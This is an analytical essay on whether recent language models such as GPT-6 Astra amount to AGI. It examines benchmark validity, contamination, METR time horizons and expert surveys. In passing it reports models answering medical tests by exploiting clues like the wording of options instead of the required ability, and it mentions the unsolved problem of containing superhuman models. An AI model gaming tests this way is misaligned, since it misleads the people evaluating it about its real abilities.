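Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of LLMs, answered Huang within hours. He wrote that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" in an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". He also asked whether Huang, as head of Nvidia, had a financial interest in declaring AGI. Huang does have that interest, but it is not evidence about Astra either way. The missing definition is the stronger complaint, because without one there is nothing in Huang's post to examine.

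Marcus had helped to write the definition based on a well-educated adult and ten cognitive abilities, but his bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, uses a separate list of ten achievements. These include laughing at the right moments in a film, mastering a new video game within hours and writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the consultancy Forrester, then objected that several items on the list look more like superintelligence, and accused independent critics of moving the goalposts. Forrester is surely right about the screenplay, since hardly any well-educated adults could write one. But the objection does not apply to the film or the video game, which ordinary people manage easily.

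Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Finding such things would show that Astra does not match every human ability, but it would not answer the charter's question about paid work, because a machine might fail at many childish things and still outperform most employees.

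Some people judged by trying the models. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, asked GPT-5.6 to move his old playlists from iTunes to Spotify. It managed, but he had to watch over it for three hours. He concluded that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI, even though the models are astounding". He was testing Astra's predecessor, however, so his experience is weak evidence about Astra. Ben Goertzel, who had helped to give AGI its name, used Astra itself and told Musser that it only did things he could do himself, though faster, and still lacked a creative spark. Doing what Goertzel can do would more than meet the standard of a well-educated adult, but Astra falls short of his own older standard, which includes learning and invention.

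The technology writer M.G. Siegler thought the declaration was bad for OpenAI. In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026), he called the company flippant for attaching such a loaded word to a product when nothing was going to change overnight, and he expected the declaration to feed the growing backlash against AI. He thought it was more important that, according to the briefing, earlier models had helped supervise Astra's training. He argued that this was a step towards AI that improves AI, and that if such work grows and speeds up, it could matter far more than any announcement.

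It was unclear whether investors believed that AGI had arrived. When American markets reopened on Tuesday 8 September, Nvidia fell by 2%, while CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, rose by 15%. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that the gains had gone to the companies most dependent on OpenAI, because Astra had put OpenAI back ahead of its rivals for the first time in about a year. Investors were reacting to competition between products, and would have reacted in much the same way if nobody had mentioned AGI. Halperin suggested looking at real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, which should rise by roughly one percentage point for each extra point of growth that people expect. Talk of 10% growth therefore implies real rates near 10%. Real rates had climbed by three or four points since 2021 but were still far below that. So investors either did not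 believe that AGI had arrived or did not expect it to do what its builders promise.

Altman's later remarks fit his stated preference for other words. In Cheeky Pint's *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*, released on 29 October 2026, he was interviewed by John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe. They discussed swarms of agents working together, the unsolved problem of keeping superhuman models inside a closed test environment, and serious flaws that OpenAI's models had found in PHP, a programming language that much of the web runs on.

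## From test scores to general intelligence: does the inference hold?

Most people who say that AGI is near or already here begin from test scores. OpenAI launched GPT-4 with a bar exam result and GPT-6 Astra with a long table of benchmarks, and talk of AGI soon followed both times. Written out, the argument looks like this:

1. The model scores at or above human level on many different tests.
2. Those tests measure abilities that are general in people, so a person who does well on them can usually do many other things well.
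3. Therefore the model has general ability.

The argument's assumption about people is well supported. Since 1904, when the psychologist Charles Spearman compared marks on different mental tests, researchers have repeatedly found that people who do well on one tend to do well on the others. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), a single common factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in such scores. Psychologists call this factor g, and it also predicts how well people do at school and work. But the conclusion is about a machine, so the argument also assumes that a test score carries the same information about a machine as about a person. Most objectors deny this second assumption, while others dispute the scores themselves.

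### GPT-4 and the "sparks" of AGI

In March 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published the first full-length defence of the argument, *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper of about 150 pages on an early version of GPT-4. They worried that the model had already seen the standard benchmarks in its training data, so they made up their own tasks, as a psychologist might. They asked it to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a programming language for technical diagrams, and to prove in rhyme that there are infinitely many primes. They also asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. GPT-4 suggested laying the eggs on the book in three rows of three and resting the laptop on top, whereas the older ChatGPT had suggested balancing the eggs on the nail.

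After similar trials in programming, medicine, law and psychology, Bubeck and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably be seen as "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI. They also reported that the model planned badly, made things up, and did not learn from experience. When asked for 7 × 4 + 8 × 8, it answered 88 instead of 92, though it could get such sums right when told to write out the steps. They admitted that their method was subjective and informal and might not meet the usual standards of scientific evaluation.

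Critics complained mainly that outsiders could not check the work. Bubeck and colleagues had used an unreleased version of the model, which OpenAI changed through further safety training before the public got access. OpenAI had not disclosed the training data either, so outsiders could not tell how much the paper's "new" tasks differed from it. Maarten Sap, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told the New York Times that the paper was an example of big companies using the research paper format for public relations.

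The paper is now mostly of historical interest, because later models easily do what GPT-4 did with difficulty. Testing a system on tasks nobody had prepared it for was a good idea, but a few dozen striking examples chosen by people with early access are weak evidence. ARC-AGI-3 applies the same idea much more carefully, with hidden games and a human baseline.

### One bar exam score, four percentiles

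OpenAI's most widely repeated claim about GPT-4 was that it scored in the top tenth on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) kept the score of 298 out of 400 and changed only the comparison group.

| GPT-4 compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test-takers | about 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
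| July test-takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| People sitting it for the first time | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 48th or 45th | 69th | 15th |

The exam has no official published percentiles. GPT-4's reported 90th percentile seems to come from an old chart for the February exam in Illinois, and most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July. In February 2021, 426 of the Illinois candidates were repeating the exam and 284 were not. To compare GPT-4 with first-time candidates, Martínez assumed that their scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 287.6. GPT-4 scored about ten points above that mean, or roughly a third of a standard deviation, which puts it at the 62nd percentile. He then removed everyone who scored below 270, the most common pass mark. Among those who remained, GPT-4 was at the 48th percentile according to his summary, or the 45th according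 to his detailed results.

The prompt also affects the score. GPT-4 got 70.9% of the multiple-choice questions right when Martínez simply asked it to answer them, and 79.5% when he used a carefully worded prompt with worked examples. Among first-time test-takers, those scores are at the 64th and 87th percentiles.

He reproduced the original multiple-choice result almost exactly but had doubts about the essay grading. Daniel Katz and the other researchers who ran the simulated exam had graded the essays against sample "good" answers from Maryland, but nobody knew what marks those samples had received. They did not report using the official marking guide, and their graders at first knew which answers came from GPT-4.

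Katz and colleagues wrote mostly about the score itself and how it compared with the average candidate's. They gave the 90th percentile in a footnote and noted there that it came from the chart for one recent sitting. Their main claim, that GPT-4 passes, still holds, since 298 is well above 270. The improvement over GPT-3.5, which was at about the 2nd percentile of first-timers, holds too. OpenAI, however, had put the percentile on its website and in its technical report, where it described its percentiles as conservative. The meaning of "human level" can vary widely with the group of people a company chooses for comparison.

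These corrections don't address a more basic problem, which is that the same score may not indicate the same abilities in a model as in a person. Half the exam is multiple choice, a task lawyers don't do for clients, and it doesn't test the law of any particular state. Human candidates take it without books, while GPT-4 was trained on a huge amount of text. A person who scores 298 without notes will probably make a decent junior lawyer, but a model with the same score may have reached it in a different way, as with Chollet's chess program.

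### Contamination and saturation

Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, can inflate its test scores. Shortly after GPT-4's release, the programmer Horace He tested it on easy problems from Codeforces, a website for programming contests. It solved all ten problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. GPT-4's training data mostly ended in September 2021, so it could have included the old problems and their solutions but not the new ones.

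A more recent case is OpenAI's results on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5%. Because the models might have read about those flaws in training, OpenAI put together a second version using flaws from June to August 2026. Astra scored 39% on this version and Sol scored 5.5%. The newer flaws may also have been harder, so contamination need not explain the whole drop. Astra still scored far higher than Sol on the newer flaws, which suggests that the progress between the two models was real, even though the perfect score greatly overstated Astra's ability.

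Another problem is that a benchmark can become saturated, meaning the best systems all score near the maximum and it no longer separates them. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the six models in OpenAI's launch table score between 92.6% and 96%, with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash near the top at 95.3%. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has models carry out tasks through a computer's command line, the same six score between 19.1% and 57.9%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash comes last. Anyone who looked only at the science questions would think the six models were about equally capable.

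Benchmarks now saturate very fast. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, every leading model it tested scored below 1%, according to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026). Forecasts of where scores will level off have not held up well. In April 2026, Krakauer fitted a curve to past results on GPQA Diamond and estimated a ceiling of 92%, which most models in OpenAI's table have since passed.

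When models score near the maximum on a test, researchers write a harder one, choosing tasks that current models fail. The benchmarks that still distinguish between models therefore focus on their weak points, and a sceptic can always find a low score. Companies do the opposite and choose high scores to announce. Neither set of results is a fair sample of the mental tasks people do, which a claim about general ability would need.

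### What a score measures in a machine

A test that is fresh, hard and fairly scored may still not measure the ability it is named for. How well it does so is called its construct validity, and LLM benchmarks have a poor record on this. In 2025 Andrew Bean of the Oxford Internet Institute and a large group of colleagues reviewed 445 of them in *Measuring What Matters*. Many claimed to measure abilities with vague or disputed definitions, such as "reasoning", and only 16% used any statistical test when comparing models.

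Medical tests are one case where this inference can fail. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, cites 2025 research in which models kept answering accurately after researchers removed key information the questions depended on, such as scans. Small changes to the questions, however, made the answers unstable. The models were presumably using other clues, such as the wording of the options, so their scores were weak evidence that they could read a scan.

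Tests can also underrate machines. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* reviews work on the difference between performance, which is what a system does on a test, and competence, which is what it is able to do. A model may have an ability but fail a test of it because the task's format also requires something the model is bad at. GPT-4, for example, got a sum wrong but could do it when allowed to write out the steps.

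Some researchers have looked for a g factor in LLMs. If g makes test scores informative about people, a similar factor in LLMs would support the inference from their scores to general intelligence. Krakauer collected published scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks and analysed them as if the models were people taking an IQ test. With five tests, the largest single factor would account for 20% of the variation in scores if the tests were unrelated and 100% if they all measured exactly the same thing. Among the 19 models that had taken all five of his main tests, it accounted for 90%, much more than the 40–60% usual in people.

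Much of this apparently strong support for general ability in LLMs could simply reflect the fact that models improve with time. Among children aged 5 to 15, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both grow with age. Similarly, later models do better than early ones at everything, so their scores rise together whether or not a single ability lies behind them. Krakauer acknowledges this, and adds that LLMs learn from much the same text and that their developers tune them for known benchmarks. When he analysed periods separately, using four tests, the common factor reached 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 and fell to 64% after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. The 64% figure rests on only four models, so it is weak evidence that models have begun to specialise. Krakauer also describes an earlier analysis of 591 models, in which Ilić and Gignac found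 a common factor of 66%. They preferred to call it "achievement", as with a pupil who has learned a lot, and saw little sign of the ability to reason about unfamiliar things.

Some researchers look inside the model instead of testing it. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported that they could read the latitude and longitude of places off the internal activity of an LLM. Many people on social media took this to mean that the LLM had built a map of the world and was more than a mimic. Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, tried the same procedure on a small, untrained neural network. They fed it a table of places with blurred coordinates and many random columns, recorded the network's activity, and fitted a linear formula from that activity to the true coordinates. The formula also gave roughly correct locations for places not used to fit it. In another experiment, a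 standard statistical technique from the early twentieth century summarised US bond yields in two numbers that closely tracked the average level of interest rates and the difference between long-term and short-term rates. People would not normally take either result as a sign of AGI.

The experiments show that a meaningful pattern inside a system is weak evidence, because a big enough network will contain traces of whatever goes into it. They do not show that LLMs lack a map, since Altmeyer and colleagues put the coordinates into their network, if only in blurred form, while the LLM received place names and had to get the geography from text. Researchers can test whether a model uses a pattern by altering the pattern and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. Kenneth Li and colleagues did this in 2022 with a small model trained on moves in the board game Othello. When they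 edited its internal record of the board, it went on to predict moves that were legal on the edited board. That is better evidence of a working model of the game, though it concerns only one game.

### The case made in Nature

The most ambitious recent version of the argument appeared in *Nature* in February 2026. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment by Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), answers yes. The four work in philosophy, linguistics and computer science, and have no product to launch.

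They rely on accumulated evidence rather than any single test. They point out that people infer each other's intelligence from conversation and behaviour, without looking inside anyone's head to check for understanding. This is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the available hypothesis that best accounts for everything observed. Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego, where they held the discussions behind their comment, summarises the evidence as three tiers. The lowest is ordinary literacy and conversation, for which they can cite a March 2025 experiment in which people judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time. Next comes expert performance, such as winning gold medals at olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. They held that LLMs had reached the first two tiers,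 and that people get credit for general intelligence on much less evidence.

Much of the comment deals with objections, which Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes at some length together with the reactions of philosophers. Its answers to the main ones run as follows:

- LLMs have no body. Neither would an alien who communicated by radio, and people would still call it intelligent. Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not diminish his intelligence.
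- LLMs set no goals of their own. The Oracle of Delphi answered only when someone asked, and a source of accurate answers would be intelligent all the same.
- LLMs make things up. People have false memories and assert them with confidence.
- LLMs need far more examples than a child. A chess master who took ten years to become one plays as well as a master who took one.
- LLMs have no model of the world. All that this requires is the ability to say what would happen if things were different, and they can do that.

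Chen and colleagues also consider it dogmatic when a sceptic's theory "always" predicts "failure just beyond current achievements". This is a fair complaint about some critics, and the history of ARC-AGI-3 supports it. But a sceptic who named a test in advance, saw a machine pass it and changed their mind would be doing what scientists should do.

The answers vary in quality. The one about made-up facts is reasonable, since nobody expects an intelligent person always to be right, although one commenter on Daily Nous noted that a professor usually has some idea where their knowledge runs out and an LLM often does not. The chess answer works only if intelligence means skill already acquired. Chollet defines it as efficiency at acquiring skill, and on that definition the difference between one year and ten is what matters. Will Conner, another commenter, found the oracle comparison too hasty.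 He suggested that general intelligence might require a system to form new goals when it meets new situations, and the comparison assumes without argument that it does not.

The word "general" is also a problem. The comment begins with a common definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. But when discussing bodies, it sets aside tasks that involve movement and says not to expect every human ability. Daniel Story pointed out on Daily Nous that a disembodied alien might be very intelligent without meeting the opening definition. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the comment slips from "general intelligence" to "Artificial General Intelligence". The comment's evidence supports the weaker claim well, that LLMs are competent across a wide range of subjects. The stronger claim would need evidence about nearly everything people do with their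 minds, including the things LLMs do poorly.

Nature printed several replies. In *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) argues that we should not compare people and LLMs by their outputs as if both were black boxes, because engineers built LLMs, optimised them to predict text, and know how they work. In Vannacci's view, this mechanism is enough to explain what LLMs do, so there is no need to add intelligence to the explanation. Anyone who wants to establish AGI must therefore show behaviour that the mechanism cannot explain.

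Vannacci's rule is too strict, because something can think even if we can explain how it does so. An engineer who knows that a model was trained to predict text still knows very little about how it proves a particular theorem, just as someone who knows that evolution favoured survival knows little about how a person proves one. If neuroscientists one day explained the human brain completely, the rule would imply that people had never been intelligent, since a known mechanism would account for everything they do.

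Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, raised a better objection on Daily Nous. A machine that looked up its answers in a gigantic table, with a sensible reply to every possible conversation, would behave perfectly but have no intelligence, so behaviour alone cannot show whether a machine is intelligent. Background knowledge also matters. A shopper can recognise real fruit at a glance, but should look more closely after learning that someone has been stocking the shelves with imitations. Maudlin thinks it is likewise reasonable to demand more evidence of intelligence from a machine built to produce human-sounding text than from a human being.

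Maudlin is right about the logic. But the table would have to be larger than the visible universe, as he says, and an LLM is nowhere near large enough to store replies to everything. When it handles a problem unlike anything in its training data, it must be working something out, well or badly, so new problems are much more informative than old exams. The working-out may still be narrow, and knowing how a system came about can reasonably make people slower to generalise from one success to the next. *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* also grants that machines may be especially good at gaming tests, but argues that this counts most strongly against inferring consciousness from behaviour, which Chen and colleagues do not do.

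In a short letter to Nature, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* (2026), Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse Chen and colleagues of lowering the original standard for AGI, which included coping with unfamiliar environments. In a longer version of their reply, they also report an experiment in which LLMs and people rated the reliability of news sources. Their ratings often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to hold back and explain their doubts, while the models gave confident ratings. The matching answers had hidden a difference in how the models and people reached them, which matters most when the evidence is weak and careful judgment is needed.

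Their list of what current systems cannot do has held up less well. In early 2026 they wrote that LLMs struggled with long chains of reasoning and had solved only isolated and perhaps obscure problems in mathematics. By the autumn, both statements needed heavy revision. *Six misconceptions about large language models* takes a more durable position, treating "LLMs think like humans" and "LLMs do not understand anything" as opposite mistakes. The first reads too much into broad performance, and the second reads too much into the fact that the system predicts text. This leaves room for a machine that generalises and reasons in some areas but lacks much else that comes with a human mind.

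### GPT-6 Astra's uneven results

OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 gives plenty of material to both sides. The company has since released a successor, which it describes in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, but the argument about AGI was mostly about these scores:

| Benchmark | Area | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Unfamiliar games | 99.9% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 97.6% |
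| Agents' Last Exam | Computer use | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Programming and command-line work | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Hard academic questions | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | Professional work | 41.4% |

This profile would be very odd in a person. Someone who solves nearly every research-level problem in mathematics would be expected to complete more than two-fifths of a set of office tasks. Yet the low scores do not by themselves put Astra below people, because a percentage does not show how well people would do on the same test. Few mathematicians could solve FrontierMath problems outside their own speciality, and nobody could answer most of Humanity's Last Exam, whose questions come from experts in many fields. The profile shows that a high score in one area is a poor guide to how Astra will do in another, though it would be a better guide for a person.

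The 99.9% depends on the harness, the software that surrounds a model and controls what it can remember. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the set-up that preserved its hidden reasoning, even with its reasoning effort set to "none". Its best result in ARC Prize's standard harness, at maximum effort, was 62.7%. OpenAI's table put the 99.9% next to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol was tested in the standard harness, so its score is comparable to Astra's 62.7%.

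That comparison was misleading, but the 99.9% is a respectable score. A human player remembers what they were thinking a moment ago, so a set-up that lets the model keep its earlier reasoning is arguably the fairer comparison with people. OpenAI says its settings do not specifically target the benchmark, and any developer can use them. The problem is that the model's score depended so heavily on these settings, which are not part of the model.

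Fortune found that OpenAI changed five published figures after the launch, TNW reports. The FrontierMath score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy use the word "benchmaxxing" for re-running a test under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI was less critical, saying that set-ups and scores often change in the last hours before a launch. He proposed that companies state what they revised. OpenAI said that most of its evaluations can vary by a few percentage points. Differences of that size between rival models therefore mean very little, but a jump from 7.8% to 62.7% is clearly too large to be explained by such variation.

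Combining benchmarks into a single score does not solve the problem of uneven performance. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, and Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra came first on it with 166 points, against 164 for Fable 5.1. Astra set a record in mathematics but was behind in software engineering. An index from the firm Artificial Analysis puts Astra about five points behind Fable 5.1 and level with Astra's predecessor. The two indexes rank the models differently because they include different tests and combine them differently, and neither choice follows from a theory of what general intelligence consists of. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) argues that rising scores cannot show that a system meets the requirements of general intelligence while the available benchmarks leave some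 of those requirements untested.

The most relevant result for OpenAI's own definition would be one on paid work. OpenAI's benchmark for this, GDPval, compares a model's output with that of experienced professionals on tasks from 44 occupations. EconoTimes (2026) notes in *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* that OpenAI reported no GDPval result for Astra.

### Open problems as evidence

Famous unsolved problems avoid several of the difficulties with benchmarks. No answer can have leaked into the training data, because none exists. Nobody has simplified the task to make it easy to mark, and a computer or a referee can check a proof regardless of who wrote it. A solution is therefore much better evidence of ability than an exam mark.

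In 2026 such solutions began to arrive. Astra helped to show that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart. The best bound had stood at 246 for more than a decade before Julia Stadlmann recently lowered it to 240. In August an unreleased version of Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the primes are distributed, but made progress on a related question, as described in Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). An internal OpenAI model then proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. This was only the second of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars, to be solved. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, rumours had circulated among mathematicians about where the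 proof came from, and OpenAI denied all the allegations. By November a proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself had been found with AI.

These results show that LLMs can do more than repeat what they have read. They also go some way towards the highest tier in the *Nature* comment, which did not claim in February that LLMs had reached it. But they are limited as evidence of general ability, for three reasons. Companies announce the problems their models solve but seldom say how many they tried, so the successes don't show how reliable the models are. Some of the models are internal, so nobody outside the company can examine them, which was also the complaint about *Sparks*. And mathematics suits machines unusually well, because they can try an enormous number of ideas and find out which ones work without waiting for an experiment or a customer. A system that excels at mathematics may still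 be bad at jobs where feedback is slow or people disagree about what a good result is.

On 11 September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but objected to companies using famous problems as a benchmark, because solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (Harris, 2026) had made a similar point in June, and Collas (2026) quotes the late Fields medallist William Thurston: "What we are producing is human understanding."

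The declaration bears on the inference, even though it is about what mathematics is for, and a machine could be generally intelligent without serving that purpose. When a person solves a famous problem, the community gets a proof and also someone who can explain the idea, say where else it might work, teach it to students and suggest what to try next. Solving a problem was a good proxy for understanding it because nearly everyone who did the first could do the second. A mathematician can test whether this also holds for a model by asking it to do those other things and judging its answers separately from the proof.

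## What “soon” rests on: trends, expert surveys and past predictions

Test scores describe existing models, so anyone who puts a date on AGI has to predict what future models will do, usually by extending a trend, asking researchers or trusting company insiders. Anyone can check the arithmetic behind a trend, but extending it only predicts the quantity that was measured. A survey draws on many researchers' knowledge, though none of them has practice at forecasting an event that has never happened. Insiders have seen models that outsiders haven't, but they also have money and reputations at stake.

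### METR's time horizon

The trend people cite most comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. In March 2025 Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed rating a model by its time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes half the time. They paid people with relevant expertise to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and timed them. Then they had models try the same tasks. Models fail more often as tasks get longer, so the researchers fitted a curve of roughly this form to each model's results:

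P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. If β were 1, it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon and 20% of the time on tasks four times as long as its horizon.

The hours in a time horizon refer to how long tasks take people. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) opens with the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which METR gave a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. METR did not mean that the model worked for that long, and models often finish much faster than people.

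In March 2025 the best time horizon was about an hour. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the best public models at up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months, down from seven months in METR's first estimate. In January METR (2026) had found a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019, but about 131 days since 2023. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of a speed-up in three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models. The post *METR Time Horizons* predicted that the pace would ease in 2026 or 2027, once training by trial and error took up a sizeable share of computing power, but METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet.

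A person who works 2,000 hours a year works about 167 hours a month. Going from 27 hours to 167 takes log₂(167/27), or about 2.6, doublings. The date then depends on which doubling time continues:

| Horizon to reach | Doublings from 27 hours | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A work month (167 hours) | 2.6 | 9.5 months: September 2027 | 18 months: about June 2028 |
| A work year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | 22 months: about October 2028 | 43 months: about July 2030 |

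The starting point is less certain than the pace. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at the faster pace it would move each date by a little over four months. The doubling time itself could be wrong if METR's harder tasks went to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

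Some tenfold increases in task length are also harder to achieve than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how a task's difficulty for an AI rises with the time it takes a human. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, and some of the trend's past growth took little improvement in ability. Above half an hour the relation is close to a straight line, which makes it safer to extrapolate from 27 hours.

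However, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. When Claude Opus 4.6 came out that month, METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

Even so, short-range forecasts of the horizon have been fairly accurate. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year. By March she thought this was far too low, as she explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). METR's November figure was close to her January forecast, though METR had changed the tasks since then. In an informal poll, METR staff gave on average a 68% chance that the horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026 and a 29% chance that it would pass 32 hours.

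### From long software tasks to AGI

If the trend holds, sometime between late 2027 and mid-2028 a model will complete month-long software tasks half the time. Concluding that such a model would be AGI requires assuming that it could also do most other mental work reliably, including work that nobody can check quickly. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes optimists using the chart to argue that AGI is close, although the chart's tasks cover only programming and AI research. Sydney Von Arx of METR, whom Thompson quotes, said that people were reading too much into the chart in "a bunch of ways".

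Companies train models by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check. METR has begun to test models on tasks that lack such answers. In November it asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

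Evidence from actual workplaces points the same way. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that OpenAI's agents finished, without help, 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff delegated to them. The agents handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models. If the horizon is the task length at which agents succeed about half the time, OpenAI's agents have a horizon of about three hours on real research work, roughly a ninth of METR's figure. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

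Believers can reasonably reply that a constant ratio between the horizons on messy work and tidy tasks only delays the date. If the horizon on messy work is always a ninth of the horizon on tidy tasks, it is 3.2 doublings behind, which is less than a year at 3.6 months per doubling.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the ratio is growing. He compared 80% horizons rather than 50% ones, because a worker who fails half the time needs constant supervision. He estimated the frontier's METR horizon on 1 September at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times the figure from inside OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the one from Google (about 9 minutes). He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than it would have on the METR trend.

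His ratios are probably too large. He reconstructed the 26.7 hours from scores on Epoch AI's general index, while METR's own November measurement was only 27 hours, even at the easier 50% standard. Some of the gap is therefore between his reconstruction and METR's tests, not between the tests and real work. The finding about growth matters more, but a few months of data from one company cannot establish it. Staff may also have started delegating harder tasks as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress.

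Even Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), who forecast early dates, wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear which horizon corresponds to full automation of coding, or whether any finite one does, although coding is the area the trend measures best.

### What AI researchers expect

The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Katja Grace and her colleagues ask people who have published at leading machine-learning conferences about "high-level machine intelligence", which they define as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They tell respondents to judge what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and to assume that science continues without major disruption.

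| Survey | Who answered | What they estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 people, many from AGI conferences | Machines do most professions as well as a typical person | 50% chance by 2040 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 researchers | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2061 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 researchers | The same | 50% by about 2060 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 researchers | The same | 50% by 2047; 10% by 2027 |
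| AI Impacts, 2023 | Others in the same sample | Machines could fully automate every occupation | 50% by 2116 |

The predicted date barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in the survey after 2022. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 survey and that one, and it seems to have surprised researchers as well as the public.

Wording made an even bigger difference. In 2023 Grace and her colleagues randomly assigned respondents to questions about either tasks or occupations, and the answers were 69 years apart. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every occupation. Respondents evidently had not thought the two questions through to the same depth, or they pictured different things. They also tended to give later dates when asked how likely AGI was by a certain year than when asked when it would reach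 a certain likelihood. The 2047 estimate is therefore far too unstable to use as a date, though it suggests that many researchers considered AGI possible within a few decades.

People who answer such surveys may also differ from those who don't. About 15% of the researchers invited in 2023 replied. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) object that only 31% replied to Müller and Bostrom's survey, and that about 68% of those respondents came from conferences Müller and Bostrom had run themselves. People who attend a conference on AGI already take the idea seriously.

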